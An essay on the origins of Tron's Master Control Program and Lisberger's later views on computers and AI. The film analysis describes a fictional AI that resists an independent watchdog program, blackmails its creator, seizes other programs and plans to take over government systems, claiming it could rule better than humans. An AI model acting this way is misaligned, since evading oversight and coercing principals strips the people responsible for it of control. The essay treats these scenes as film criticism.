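# Steven Lisberger and the Master Control Program: how Tron's rogue AI was conceived and read

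## How Lisberger and his collaborators arrived at the Master Control Program, 1976 to 1981

The American animator Steven Lisberger wrote and directed *Tron*, a science fiction film that Disney released in 1982. Its villain is the Master Control Program, or MCP, software that begins as a chess game and grows until it runs a corporation's computers. People now call such a character a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

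The film's hero is Kevin Flynn (Jeff Bridges), a programmer who used to work for the corporation Encom and wants to prove that an executive there, Ed Dillinger (David Warner), stole his video games. The evidence is in Encom's mainframe, a large central computer that many people share through terminals. The MCP controls the mainframe and has gained its power by absorbing other programs. Christie notes in *TRON* that it is also good at patching into outside computers such as the Pentagon's. When Flynn breaks in, the MCP turns a laser on him and converts him into data inside the machine, where programs look like the humans who wrote them and speak of those humans, the Users, much as believers speak of gods. Flynn and a security program named Tron destroy the MCP, and Flynn returns with his proof and takes over Encom.

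Lisberger told Strickland (2017), in *Tron*, an episode of the technology podcast TechStuff, that he comes from New York and studied film for five years at the School of the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston. He then ran his own company in the city, making mostly animation. Patterson (1982), in *The Making of Tron*, an article for the trade magazine American Cinematographer, adds that early in his career he was nominated for a Student Academy Award, did jobs for ABC and PBS, and received a $10,000 grant from the American Film Institute for a six-minute animated parody of the Olympics. With Donald Kushner, a Boston attorney and theatrical producer, Lisberger began expanding the parody into a feature-length television film, *Animalympics*. The two men went to the west coast in 1977 with NBC's money for that project, and they brought a treatment for *Tron* (a prose outline of the story) with them.

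### The neon warrior, Pong and the programmers

Lisberger has told the story of the idea in two different orders. The longer version, in Den of Geek's 2010 interview *Justin Springer and Steven Lisberger, co-producers of Tron*, starts with a drawing. Animators in the 1970s were fond of backlighting, which means shining light through parts of the artwork so that they glow on film. Lisberger's studio used the look to design a warrior made of neon line and called him Tron, short for "electronic". Studio animator John Norton designed the figure, according to a 1998 interview with Lisberger that the film channel TCM quotes. Lisberger also gave a business reason for the character in GameRevolution's *Tron Legacy Interview*, saying that an animation studio needed a character of its own and that "TRON was supposed to be our Mickey Mouse."

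The warrior had no setting until Lisberger saw Pong, an early video game in which two players bat a dot across a screen, and decided that this was the arena for him. The studio still had no story. Lisberger had become interested in computer-generated animation at MIT, where he met programmers whose faith in what he called "this new realm" impressed him. He told Den of Geek, "we didn't have deeper character issues or motivations until we met programmers". He estimated that all of this came together within six months to a year.

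In the account Patterson published in 1982, Lisberger's idea began with video games. He saw them for the first time at 26, wanted to make a film about them, and immediately realized that backlit and computer animation would suit the subject. This account does not mention the neon warrior. It is much closer to the events than the later versions, but it also dates from the summer when Disney was promoting a film about video games. The later versions agree with one another and name the artist, which is some evidence in their favor. Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, dates Lisberger's encounter with Pong to 1976, which is reasonably consistent with a treatment already existing in 1977.

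Neither version has a villain. The warrior and the arena could have produced a film about a tournament. The programmers gave Lisberger something for the characters to fight over. He told Den of Geek that there were no personal computers in the ordinary sense then. People could own machines that ran only on machine language, and those who worked with the Defense Department had ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The programmers hoped that the world would be much better if everyone could get at the information in computers and use them to communicate. Lisberger adopted that hope, which he now calls "hopelessly idealistic". In 1982 he made a related complaint, comparing computing to photography, whose technical talk makes outsiders feel excluded.

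A story about access needs someone who denies it, and in the finished film the MCP does this by cutting programs off from their Users. Lisberger does not describe this reasoning in either account, so it is an inference, but it would explain why the villain of a film about video games is system software rather than, say, a rival player.

### Thirty-six outlines and a $300,000 package

According to TCM, the script went through 36 outlines and 18 rewrites before Lisberger and Kushner were satisfied. Patterson describes Lisberger storyboarding every shot with Bill Kroyer and Jerry Rees, two animators from *Animalympics*, while he rewrote the script. At this stage the film was to be mostly animated with a live-action opening, and Lisberger and Kushner meant to finance it independently.

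They put about $300,000 into development. TCM says the money was their own and paid for a package to show to studios, with a script, storyboards for the whole film, designs, and a sample reel of the proposed effects. The package already included the MCP. Lisberger told Strickland that his own artists had drawn the MCP, the light cycles (the film's racing motorcycles) and the solar sailer (its flying ship) before anyone at Disney was involved. He told Den of Geek that the MCP was drawn by Roger Allers, whom he called his "right-hand guy" and who went on to direct *The Lion King*.

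The partners could not raise the $4 million or $5 million they wanted from private investors, and Universal turned the project down. Jim Hill Media's review *William Kallay book reveals “How Tron Changed Visual Effects and Disney Forever”* (2012) quotes Kushner's worry that Disney, as the leader in traditional animation, would have no interest in computer simulation or would want to develop its own. The partners decided to try Disney after Bonnie MacBird, the film's first screenwriter, heard that an executive there, Tom Wilhite, was open to new things. She went with Lisberger and Kushner to pitch to him.

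Disney thought the film would cost $10 million or $12 million and hesitated to give that sum to a first-time producer and a first-time director, so it first paid for a test reel. The test showed a Frisbee champion, Sam Schatz, throwing a disc, one of the film's planned weapons. The crew then put the footage through the compositing process to see whether an actor's face would survive it. The result persuaded the studio, and the script went through another rewrite and round of storyboards with Disney's input.

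*TRON* (Haas, 1981) is a fourth draft of the screenplay, dated April 6, 1981, and its title page credits an earlier screenplay by Lisberger and MacBird as its basis. It opens on a dark screen. Lines of code appear, a glowing human figure takes shape in response to them, and a voice explains that "artificial intelligence programs are being designed to assist us". The term "artificial intelligence" was therefore in the script's first lines more than a year before the film's release, and the voice presents AI as a helper. The MCP, the program that stops helping, comes later in the story.

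### Lisberger's account of the MCP

Lisberger gave his fullest explanation of the character in the 2017 interview, 35 years after the film. Strickland asked whether anything specific had inspired the MCP, "perhaps with any other organizations that might have three letters in their name". Lisberger did not respond to the hint. He said that the character had been machine-like from the beginning, that it had "a sort of Wizard of Oz component" of smoke and mirrors, and that it "all started with that little chess player". He did not say who or what the chess player was, but he most likely meant that the MCP begins in the film as a chess program, so there is something small behind the huge front.

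Lisberger got the idea for the MCP's face on a visit to Information International Inc. (Triple-I), one of the companies that made the film's computer imagery. Triple-I had created a computer-generated juggler, a silent man in a top hat who stood in one spot and moved only his arms. Lisberger saw the juggler and pictured a human face, like the Wizard's, on the machine exterior his studio had been designing for the MCP. Patterson's article confirms that Lisberger was visiting Triple-I during the project's independent phase, long before he had any work to give the company.

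The computers of the day could not render a talking face in flesh tones, so the MCP's face is a wire frame with no surface. The crew recorded David Warner's voice, altered it, and matched the face to the soundtrack, as in ordinary animation. Lisberger believes the MCP was the first talking character made with computer graphics. To put the images on film in 1980, the production used a recorder with a resolution of 6,000 lines. Lisberger told Den of Geek that it had come from the Defense Department, where it had been part of a spy system. He pointed out the irony that a film about ordinary people getting access to computers had used military surveillance equipment to produce some of its villain's footage.

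Lisberger said he had always pictured the MCP as a food processor or juicer that takes in programs and "juices them to extract their information". He also liked the idea that a character could be outside the MCP or inside it, as when it closes around Sark, its chief henchman, and he saw these as two ways of relating to technology in general. He said the MCP's shape changed little over the years, though the industrial designer Syd Mead improved it a great deal.

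Lisberger's memory of the juggler is concrete, refers to a real company's work, and explains a specific feature of the design. His comparison of the MCP to the Wizard of Oz is a little less reliable as evidence of how the character was conceived. A few minutes before he was asked about the MCP, he had been discussing *The Wizard of Oz* and comparing Dorothy with Flynn, and he referred back to that exchange when he likened the MCP to the Wizard. The conversation may have reminded him of an old comparison, or he may have made the comparison sound more important than it was at the time.

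In either case, the answer explains why the MCP has a face, why the face is made of lines, and why the character consumes other programs. Lisberger does not mention any theory of machine intelligence or any researcher's warning, and he does not argue why a capable program might turn against its makers. The food processor comes closest, since it describes a system that grows by taking what others hold, but it is a designer's image, not a prediction.

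Lisberger had been more forthcoming about the three-letter organization eight years earlier, in /Film's *Tron Legacy Set Interview* of June 2009. He recalled his generation believing that "if we could just kill the big bad MCP IBM machine", all would be well. IBM was the dominant maker of mainframes. He said that Bill Gates had done to IBM what Tron does to the MCP, getting his disk into the heart of the mainframe and so freeing the personal computer, and that the film's story had therefore "sort of" come true.

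This is decent evidence that Lisberger associates the MCP with IBM, and weaker evidence that he did so while writing. The comparison with Gates is plainly hindsight. Lisberger presented his remark about the "MCP IBM machine" as a description of what he and his contemporaries felt at the time, but he made it almost three decades later, on the set of a sequel. When Strickland gave him a chance to repeat it, he talked about a juggler instead. No reliable record has turned up of what Lisberger says about the MCP in the commentary or the making-of documentary on the 2002 anniversary DVD.

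Whether the Master Control Program's name came from Burroughs, a computer dictionary or one of Lisberger's technical advisers is an open question. Burroughs, a competitor of IBM, sold mainframes with an operating system of the same name, also shortened to MCP, years before *Tron*. Someone on the production had probably heard of it, but that is only a guess. In Kallay's 2011 interview, *Steven Lisberger and Joseph Kosinski*, Lisberger recalls searching a thin paperback computer dictionary, about fifteen pages with eight entries on each, for words that sounded provocative. He named the Recognizer, the film's hulking flying guard, that way, but he does not mention the MCP in the interview.

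### MacBird, Kay and the question of credit

The account so far rests mainly on Lisberger's word, but he was not the only writer. Bonnie MacBird read thousands of scripts as a development executive at Universal from 1975 to 1979, then left for Lisberger's studio and worked on *Tron* for two years. *Bonnie MacBird*, a biography from the Los Angeles chapter of the computer graphics society SIGGRAPH, describes her as "the original writer" and as producer of early test shoots that combined live action with animation. Reactor credits her with the first several drafts and says that, after many rewrites and a dispute over credits, she received a shared story credit but no screenplay credit. Reactor lists only Lisberger for the screenplay, while TCM also lists Charles Haas, who wrote the 1981 draft.

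MacBird also brought in Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) who had helped invent the graphical user interface. She tells the story in an interview excerpt that a reader posted in reply to *Was Alan Bradley named after Alan Kay*, yannis's question on a question-and-answer site. She and Lisberger met several scientists, and Kay was the last interview of the day. On the plane back, she says, "I knew that we had to have a character based on Alan Kay", and she set out to write the character and hire Kay as technical consultant. The character became Alan Bradley, the programmer who creates Tron. MacBird and Kay later married.

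Other accounts differ on how the two sides met. In Reactor's version, Kay noticed the project through a mention in Variety and persuaded Lisberger to use computer-generated images. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Lisberger's statements that he had discovered computer animation at MIT and had followed MAGI, one of the imaging companies, since the mid-1970s. The date of the meeting is also uncertain. The Hedgehog Review's *Rise of the Machines*, drawing on Matthew Kirschenbaum's history of word processing, dates MacBird's visit to PARC to 1978, but according to her biography she still worked at Universal then. A visit in 1979 would fit better.

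The sources agree that Kay was involved with the script in some way. According to *First movie script written with computer or word processor?*, a forum thread in which a reader summarizes Kirschenbaum's book, Kay let MacBird use an Alto, PARC's early personal computer, and *Tron* became the first film script known to have been written on a word processor. She sent versions to PARC over a telephone link, and Kay helped edit them there, according to dicinema.it (2025). She chose a font that looked like typewriting so that the studio would not notice.

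Cinemore's *“Tron” The first full-scale CG movie in history*, a Japanese history of the production, makes the strongest claim for Kay's contribution. It credits him with the ideas of programs with individual personalities, the light cycles, and an MCP that defies its users and controls the space inside the computer. If this is right, the central idea of the villain came from a working computer scientist, and the MCP has a more technical origin than Lisberger's talk of jugglers and juicers suggests.

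This claim needs caution because Cinemore names no source for it. Cinemore also dates the start of the project to 1979, two years after Lisberger and Kushner carried a treatment west, and says that Lisberger and his friends knew almost nothing about computers, which is hard to square with his visits to MIT and the imaging companies. MacBird's quoted recollection covers the human character and the consulting job but not the MCP. An older programmers' wiki, which yannis quotes, claims that Alan's fight against a "command-line oriented" MCP was a deliberate allegory of Kay's life. MacBird confirms that Kay was the model for Alan, but she does not say there that the MCP stood for anything in Kay's career.

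Still, Kay could plausibly have had the idea. He had spent the 1970s trying to build computers that a child could use, at a time when most computing meant sharing a machine that someone else controlled. A master program that shuts out its Users is close to the opposite of what he was working for. He could easily have sharpened a villain that MacBird or Lisberger had already sketched. MacBird's earliest drafts could settle the question, especially anything she wrote before the trip to PARC. Haas's script, a fourth draft from April 1981, does not show who first wrote down a program that turns on its Users, because the story had already passed through Lisberger, MacBird, Kay and Disney.

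## What the Master Control Program does in the 1982 film, and why programs believe in Users

The film gives the Master Control Program (MCP) a history, which the audience has to piece together from remarks scattered over 96 minutes. The earliest event comes from Dumont, an elderly program who guards the tower where programs talk to the outside world. In quotations collected by the television show Extra (2010), he says he is "Old enough to remember when the MCP was just a chess program". Summaries of the film disagree about who wrote that chess program. Some credit Walter Gibbs (Barnard Hughes), who founded Encom in his garage, and say Dillinger later took over the program. Fandom, a fan-written encyclopedia, credits Dillinger. The dialogue points to Dillinger, who tells the MCP that he wrote it. The MCP does not dispute this at the time, but it later tells Sark, its henchman, that no single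 User wrote it.

Both statements can be true because most of the MCP is made up of programs that belonged to other people. It takes programs from outside companies, even ones with ordinary jobs. Among its prisoners, Ram does actuarial calculations for insurance, and Crom calculates compound interest at a savings and loan. Movie Mistakes' *Tron (1982)* transcribes Crom's protest to a guard that he gets out of breath checking Treasury bill rates. If a program looks powerful or useful, Sark sends it to the MCP's core, where the MCP absorbs it and gains its abilities. The other programs fight in video games until they die.

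### What the staff notice

Encom's employees see very little of this. Alan Bradley (Bruce Boxleitner) is locked out of his own work and complains that Dillinger has cut off everyone with "Group-7 access". He adds that the system has had "more bugs than a bait store" since Dillinger got the Master Control Program. To Alan, the MCP is bad software brought in by an unpopular boss. He blames Dillinger for the lockout, although plot summaries sometimes attribute it to the MCP. Dillinger defends it to him as a precaution against a hacker. Flynn has in fact been hacking the system, using a program called Clu to look for proof of Dillinger's theft.

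In a conversation that Murphy (2026) quotes at length in *Tron (1982)*, Gibbs tries to calm Alan by telling him that computers are only machines and cannot think. Alan answers that some programs will be thinking soon. Gibbs replies, "Won't that be grand?", and adds, "Computers and the programs will start thinking and the people will stop." Lowe, in *Walt Disney's Century*, put that last sentence at the head of a retrospective on the film.

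Gibbs's line is a sarcastic joke, but he is worried that people will stop thinking once machines can do it for them, which could happen without any machine having bad intentions. He is not warning about the MCP, because he does not know what it is and has just denied that such a thing could exist. In the plot, however, Alan, Gibbs and their colleague Lora Baines (Cindy Morgan) never stop thinking, and the MCP gains its power by theft and threats. Dillinger comes closest to what Gibbs fears, since he has let a program run the company for him. The audience knows more than Gibbs at this point, having already watched the MCP interrogate and destroy Clu.

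### Why Tron must not run

Alan's blocked project is Tron, a security program that monitors all contacts between Encom's system and other systems and shuts down anything unscheduled. When he goes to see Dillinger about it and explains what it does, Dillinger asks whether it is part of the Master Control Program. Alan says it will run independently and "can watchdog the MCP as well".

Both parts of Alan's description threaten the MCP. The MCP grows through unscheduled contacts with other systems, which Tron would stop. Tron would also run independently. If it were a component of the MCP, as Dillinger's question supposes, the MCP could tell it what to ignore. Alan has designed Tron as a general safeguard and is rather proud of it. He doesn't suspect the MCP of anything, and he doesn't know that Dillinger has more to fear from an honest audit than anyone else at Encom.

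After Alan's visit, the MCP tells Dillinger that it won't let an outside program oversee its activities and that it wants Tron kept out of the system. *Tron (1982)*, an entry in Kinolab's database of film clips, places the scene where the MCP reveals its ambition and blackmails Dillinger at just over 25 minutes, so the audience knows for most of the film that Dillinger is no longer in charge.

In the central exchange, as transcribed on TV Tropes' fan-compiled page *Quotes / A.I. Is a Crapshoot*, Dillinger objects, "I wrote you!" and the MCP answers that it has become 2,415 times smarter since then. When Dillinger asks what it wants with the Pentagon, it says it wants the same thing it wants with the Kremlin. It says it is bored with corporations and that, with the information it can reach, it can run things "900 to 1200 times better than any human."

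Murphy and Christie's preview both place the MCP inside the Pentagon's computers already, but in the scene itself the Pentagon is its next target. The Kremlin's place on the list is more revealing, because military computers in American Cold War films usually had a side, and the MCP has none. It acts out of boredom and a belief in its own competence, which it treats as settling who ought to govern, rather than out of a grudge against humanity or a misunderstood instruction. Nobody in the film tests its claim that it can run things 900 to 1200 times better than any human.

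When Dillinger tries to reassert himself, the MCP threatens to give a newspaper the file that proves the theft. He has relied on the MCP to keep Flynn away from that file, so the program guarding his secret can also expose him. He complies, and the MCP controls him without needing a weapon or robot.

The MCP uses physical force only once, later in the film, when Flynn gets into the building and sits down at a terminal in the laser laboratory. It turns the laser on him and brings him into the machine, where it expects the games to kill him. This is a strange decision for something so clever, because it puts the best programmer in the story inside the system he is trying to break, on the same game grid where the MCP already holds Tron prisoner. The film gives no good reason why the MCP keeps Tron alive when it erased Clu within minutes.

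### How the MCP falls

Tron, Flynn and Ram escape during a light cycle race. Tron reaches Dumont's tower and contacts Alan, who gives him the information he needs to destroy the MCP. Sark catches up with them, appears to kill Tron, and takes his captives to the core. Tron arrives there alive and badly wounds Sark, and the MCP transfers all its functions to Sark to keep him fighting. A shield still protects the MCP. Flynn tells Yori, Lora's counterpart in the machine, that he is going to jump into the beam because "It's the only way to help Tron." The jump distracts the MCP, a gap opens in the shield, and Tron throws his disc through it.

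Destroying the MCP takes all three of them. Alan writes the code, Tron delivers it, and Flynn opens the shield, which he can do only because the MCP made the mistake of bringing him inside. With the MCP gone, the lockouts end and programs can reach their Users again. Dumont had predicted something like the MCP's fall under torture. In the version of his speech on TV Tropes, he tells Sark that the MCP "started small and he'll end small".

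### What a program means by a User

Tron needs Alan's code, and to get it he has to believe that Alan is there. Most programs in the film no longer have direct evidence that Users exist, because the MCP has closed the channels through which Users spoke to them. The MCP also treats belief in Users as an offense. Sark lets captured programs renounce the belief and join the MCP's forces. Those who refuse go into the games with poor odds.

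When Crom warns his guard that his User, a Mr. Henderson, will be very angry, the guard sighs, "Great. Another religious nut." The joke works because the audience knows Mr. Henderson is a branch manager at a savings and loan. He probably did not write Crom. In the film, a program's User can be the person who wrote it or someone who only relies on it.

The resemblance between programs and their makers is easier to see in the main cast. Boxleitner plays both Alan and Tron, Hughes plays both Gibbs and Dumont, and Clu has Flynn's face. When Flynn first meets Tron, he mistakes him for his friend and calls him Alan. In the dialogue on Movie Mistakes, Tron asks where Flynn heard the name, because it is "The name of my User." Instead of explaining, Flynn claims to be a program whose User knows Alan.

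The religious parallel is plainest in the tower. Before letting Tron through, Dumont speaks of the visible extending "into the realm of the invisible", and then light falls on Tron from above as he hears Alan. TV Tropes cites the light and the joy on Tron's face as the moment that makes the analogy clear. The scene is also a data transfer, and Tron leaves with code on his disc. The film leaves no doubt that his belief is correct, because Users exist and one of them has been trying to reach him.

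The MCP talks to Dillinger every day, so it knows that Users exist. It persecutes programs that believe in them because it has reason to fear how the belief affects their behavior. Crom thinks he exists to calculate interest for Mr. Henderson, and Tron thinks he exists to guard the system for Alan. A program with such a belief has a purpose that the MCP did not set and cannot change by giving an order. Clu shows this near the start of the film, when the MCP offers to make things easier for him if he names his User, and he refuses and dies for it. In that case the MCP also wants the name so it can identify the hacker.

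Programs find it harder to believe in Users without news from outside. When Ram asks Tron whether he thinks the Users are still there, Tron replies, "They better be." He does not want to break out and find only cold circuits waiting for him. By cutting communications, the MCP stops Alan from installing a watchdog and also gives programs a reason to doubt that anyone installed them at all. In a passage from the film's novelization, quoted by the fan blog Yori Lives, Tron remembers that Users had been generous with their power, whereas the MCP and Sark rule partly "by privation, keeping their subjects weak". This account of their weakness comes from the book, but it fits the drowsy, underpowered programs on screen.

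The human characters have a similar quarrel. Dillinger tells Gibbs that Encom is no longer the business Gibbs started in his garage, and that it now bills accounts in thirty countries and builds defense systems. Gibbs answers that Dillinger can remove men like him and Alan from the system, but they helped create it, and "our spirit remains in every program we design". Dillinger says he has better things to do than have "religious discussions". The guard who mocks Crom uses the same word to dismiss the idea that people who made a thing still have some stake in it.

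Flynn's arrival complicates the programs' faith in Users. He is a User and can do things in the machine that no program can, but he has very little idea what he is doing. He discovers, largely by trying, that he can repair a wrecked Recognizer. When the solar sailer needs a way past its pursuers, he creates a new path for it on the spot and passes this off as elementary physics. Tron supposes that a User must have been following a plan all along, but Flynn tells him that Users, like programs, mostly do what they seem to be meant to do. Flynn also remarks that on the other side of the screen "it all looks so easy". Tron takes the news calmly and keeps fighting for the Users, which suggests that his loyalty never depended on their being wise.

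### Lisberger's explanations in 1982 and 1983

In his comments from the period, Lisberger talked about access and said little about gods. Wise (1982), in *Disney Empire Strikes Back*, a preview for the computer magazine InfoWorld, reported that he wanted the film to address a widening gap between people who understood computers and people who did not. He saw video games as a way to bridge that gap, and hoped that linking them with computers would reduce some people's fear of technology. He told her that the film tries to stress that "we all have access to the alternative reality that is the computer world". In his view, getting in depends on being able to say that we are not terrified and can learn from it.

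In Lisberger's view, fear comes from being shut out, and the story supports him in its own way. Alan is helpless while his terminal is dead, and the victory opens the lines of communication. The view is still surprising from Lisberger, because in his film a computer uses a laser to kidnap the hero. His remedy was for more people to use computers, and he did not suggest to Wise that anyone should build less capable programs.

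He gave a different explanation the following spring in *Exploring the "TRON" Phenomenon* (1983), a magazine feature promoting the film's premiere on The Disney Channel. He described a "disturbing notion" that "bits and pieces of us all" had ended up inside computers. Every bank card, tax return, driver's license and magazine subscription puts a little more of a person into what he called the ComputerWorld. According to the feature, the concept behind *Tron* is that these parts of our identities want to communicate.

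Although the promotional interview came nine months after release, there is decent evidence that the idea was already in the film. Gibbs's line about spirit makes nearly the same point. So does a prologue that Extra found only in some international and DVD releases, in which a narrator explains that because Users created the world of programs, "part of us lives there too". This makes programs extensions of people. By contrast, the narrator who opens Haas's fourth draft, from April 1981, asks whether programs are only electrical impulses or "a new form of life", which treats them as possible beings in their own right. The finished film doesn't fully settle on either view. Tron has Alan's face and purpose, but he also has friends and doubts that Alan knows nothing about.

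Lisberger's examples do not fit the plot perfectly. A tax return is information that an institution holds about someone, who may never see it again. Most of the programs that appear as characters in *Tron* were written by programmers, who deliberately put themselves into the machine and want their work back. Encom's ordinary customers have no counterparts on the grid. The 1983 account describes a worry about personal data that the film touches on, at most, through the MCP's drive to acquire other people's files.

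In the 2017 interview with Strickland, Lisberger offered a third explanation, comparing Flynn to a shaman who restores lost spirits. He admitted that he saw this only afterwards, so it isn't evidence of what he meant in 1982. It does fit what he was saying in 1983, since someone has to go in and fetch those missing pieces of ourselves. But a shaman normally makes the journey on purpose and for the patient's sake, whereas Flynn goes in because a laser hits him while he is looking for a file of his own. Lisberger's 1982 remark to Rolling Stone, quoted by TCM, is plainer and describes the film better: the hero enters an electronic world "that he's helped create, and has to deal with it".

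### Rogue AI or executive's tool

If programs resemble their makers, the MCP should resemble Dillinger, and the 1982 press generally described it that way. Wise wrote that the MCP "takes on the (evil) nature of the executive" once the story moves into the machine. Patterson called it "Dillinger's Master Control Program", and Christie described it as belonging to Flynn's former boss. Wise and Christie wrote before the film opened, and Lisberger had seen only one completed reel when he spoke to Wise. Their wording probably reflects the outline Disney was giving journalists more than close study of the scenes between the MCP and Dillinger.

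Even so, much in the film supports reading *Tron* as a story about a crooked vice president and his software. Warner plays Dillinger and also voices the MCP. Dillinger made his career by taking Flynn's programs and calling them his own, and the MCP does the same to savings banks and insurers on a larger scale. Both shut out the people who built the system. Dillinger even accepts the blame, telling the MCP that he programmed it to want too much.

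That reading is hard to reconcile with what happens when the two disagree. Dillinger is alarmed to hear about the Pentagon, because he wants to keep his large office and his secret, and an attack on the American military would endanger both. The MCP overrules him by blackmailing him with evidence of the crime that made him powerful, which is not how a tool treats its owner. On a closer look, the casting also counts against that reading. As Patterson notes, Dillinger's counterpart in the machine, played by the same actor, is Sark. Sark takes orders from the MCP and is frightened of it, and Dillinger is in much the same position in the office.

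The MCP is therefore a rogue AI in the ordinary sense. It got its methods and probably its greed from Dillinger, but not its goals. It runs one company and plans to control two governments. That is well short of an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people would hold decisive control over institutions or the world.

For most of the film, it makes little practical difference to Alan and Gibbs whether Dillinger is giving the MCP orders or taking them. They would be locked out either way, and they never learn which is true. The answer does affect how the problem can be solved. Firing Dillinger at the 30-minute mark would have left the MCP in place. Destroying the MCP also ends Dillinger's career, because once nothing is guarding the file, the evidence prints out before he arrives at work the next morning and finds the machine dead.

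## What Lisberger has said about computers and AI since, 2010 to 2026

In early 2010, at a screening of the trailer for the sequel *Tron: Legacy*, someone in the audience asked whether the MCP would return. Its director, Joseph Kosinski, replied that the first film had ended with the MCP's destruction. Lisberger, a co-producer of the sequel, added of the MCP, "That's the old technology of the mainframe and that's sort of obsolete," according to Jay West's transcript for a Los Angeles Times blog.

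This remark was fair about hardware, since by 2010 computers were on most desks and in many pockets, and a villain whose power came from guarding one shared machine looked dated. But the MCP's drive to take over other programs and its certainty that it should govern do not depend on a mainframe, and the sequel's makers still wanted an artificial tyrant. Kosinski went on to describe the new villain, Clu, as "kind of the next level of artificial intelligence".

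Flynn makes this Clu in the 1980s as a copy of himself and a more advanced version of the hacking program that the MCP erases in the first film. According to the sports and entertainment site Yardbarker, Flynn programs Clu to "create the perfect system", and Clu sets up a dictatorship inside the computer to do it.

### The taskmaster

Lisberger explained the change of villain in JoBlo's *Exclusive Interview*, before the sequel opened that December. The MCP, he said, was "one kind of technological threat", a program that would stop people from doing what they had a right to do in cyberspace. Clu stood for technology that relentlessly demands efficiency from its users. His example was a search engine that asks whether you meant to search for something else. He asked the interviewer whether it was tiring to feel that "the computer doesn't want your mistakes". If people complain, he said, the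 taskmaster can answer that they gave it the job.

The MCP discards its maker's wishes and blackmails him, while much of the harm Clu does comes from pursuing, without judgment, an order that Flynn really gave. Lisberger's own illustrations were about people more than intelligent machines. He talked about parents absorbed in their cellphones while their children sat in strollers, and joked that the parents "must be talking to CLU". He also worried about people who treat each other as information and even wish they could delete a person as easily as an email.

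That year, Lisberger told Den of Geek that the 1982 *Tron* had urged people to get their hands on a computer and get connected when there was really no way for them to do it. He said that his generation "dreamt so big and didn't follow through". He had imagined audiences leaving the theater as different people. Instead, parents in their late thirties came out alarmed, and their ten-year-olds noticed and decided that the film was for them. Some of those children grew up to be the producers and executives who made the sequel. So he did not think that the first film's case for access had failed outright, only that it had reached people a generation late.

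In the same interview he compared the MCP to the Wizard of Oz, and said that underneath "he's just a bunch of bits and bytes". This puts the comparison at least seven years before he made it to Strickland, though the interviewer had brought up Oz first, and Lisberger said that his team had not been pursuing the parallel deliberately. It also shows how he regarded the machine villain in 2010, as a big face with nothing much behind it. What troubled him more was the behavior of people online. Anonymity and "toxic personalities" were cutting people off from who they really were, he said, and cyberspace was turning into a Rorschach test of our condition. (In a Rorschach test, people reveal themselves by what they see in an inkblot.)

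### Lining up to hand over the data

By 2017 Lisberger was thinking mostly about the personal data people had given away. He told Strickland that when he made *Tron*, everybody worried that computers would take their personal data and use it against them. Nobody predicted that there would be no battle over it, he said, because "we would line up to hand it over." He gave Facebook as an example. He had consulted some of the leading people in computing at the time, and a few had suggested changes to the story, but none had warned him about this. He admitted that the film had missed it too.

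That is mostly right, although he had come closer than he remembered. In 1983 he was already listing bank cards and magazine subscriptions as ways people put pieces of themselves into computers, and magazine subscriptions are voluntary. He had not foreseen how enthusiastically people would do it.

His explanation was that computers offer people a bargain in which the machines take over the reasoning and people spend the time they save on their feelings. People get an adding machine so that they can go to the movies instead of doing the math, then a spell checker, and soon perhaps a self-driving car. He said philosophers had dreamed for centuries of a world guided by reason, because feelings had too much influence. Now machines did the reasoning, and people used Twitter to broadcast their feelings the moment they had them. He himself connected this to Donald Trump's presidency, then in its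 first year.

This is very close to Gibbs's joke in the film that computers will start thinking and people will stop. It explains habit better than politics, since people voted with their feelings long before they had calculators. People hand their thinking over to computers in small, sensible steps, without anyone forcing them.

Strickland also suggested to Lisberger that *Tron* had anticipated the singularity, which Strickland described as humans raising themselves to a new level, perhaps by merging with machines. Lisberger responded by talking about digital doubles and did not mention machines with aims of their own. The information about each person keeps growing, he said, until we have come as close as we can to copying ourselves. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that people take refuge in the digital world because it is finite and they feel they can manage it, whereas the universe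 confounds them.

He called *Tron* "so idealistic" in Variety that same year, a remark Cartoon Research later quoted. In 2022 he said more specifically that the hope of securing democracy by putting tools in everyone's hands had proved wrong. He had argued in 1982 that people feared computers because they were shut out of them, but by 2022 they had access, and he did not think it had been enough.

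### Mistakes, mirrors and parents

Lisberger's fullest remarks on AI come from 2025, when Disney was promoting the third film, *Tron: Ares*. On July 25 he joined the cast at Comic-Con in San Diego and said that the most important thing was to "kick this technology around artistically before it kicks us around". Newsday (2025) also quotes him as "weary about hearing all the grim news about the future". The Nerds of Color's *The Grid Takes Over Hall H at the 'TRON: Ares' Panel* (2025) has a longer version of his remarks, in which he said the way to avoid such a future was to bring in talented people like the film's crew and inspire the young with what the technology can do. That Hashtag Show (2025) also reports him saying that AI had "become real life", which he found "even more far out than the film".

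In the October issue of SFX, a science fiction magazine, he repeated the line about kicking and again said he was weary of apocalyptic predictions. /Film's *Tron's Creator Thinks The Original Disney Movie Got One Thing Very Wrong* quotes the passage, in which he called the makers of the first film "very naive" and optimistic. He then discussed AI systems that hallucinate, or present falsehoods as facts. Other people were shocked by this, but he called it "a blessing" and "quite charming", and said he would be much more scared if someone told him that AI never makes mistakes.

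Lisberger does not explain in the quoted passage why an AI without mistakes would be frightening. He may have meant that people would have no grounds for overruling such a machine, or that the claim would be false and people would believe it. His wording ("if someone tells me") fits the second reading slightly better. Either way, people would stop checking. One example is the MCP in the first film, since nobody tests its boasts. Clu and his perfect system are another.

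Lisberger may also just like mistakes. He told Strickland that the crew of the first film rarely had time to redo a shot, so when something went wrong they asked how to work the error into the picture or the story. Bridges, for example, had invented a special voice for the original Clu but played the character's death in his own, and neither he nor Lisberger noticed. Lisberger came to enjoy the slip because it was as if the program had turned into a User just before the end. This attitude is useful to an animator with a deadline, but much less so to someone who has asked an AI system about a medicine and received the wrong dose.

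His other comparisons go back further. In a Polygon interview that Yardbarker quotes, he said that the effort to create AI was "probably going to reveal more about us than about technology". He called it a mirror and asked whether we would use it in a positive way. He had made the same point about cyberspace in 2010, when he compared it to a Rorschach test, and the idea goes back to Tron, where programs have the faces of the people who wrote them.

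In 2010, while explaining a sequel about a father and a son, Lisberger also told JoBlo that the programs in the first film look up to Users as small children look up to their parents, believing that they can do anything. He said that children eventually have to learn otherwise. In 2025 he applied the comparison to AI but was less sure which side was the parent. /Film quotes him asking, "who's going to be the adult in this relationship?" He added that he longed for a more adult attitude in the world, particularly in America.

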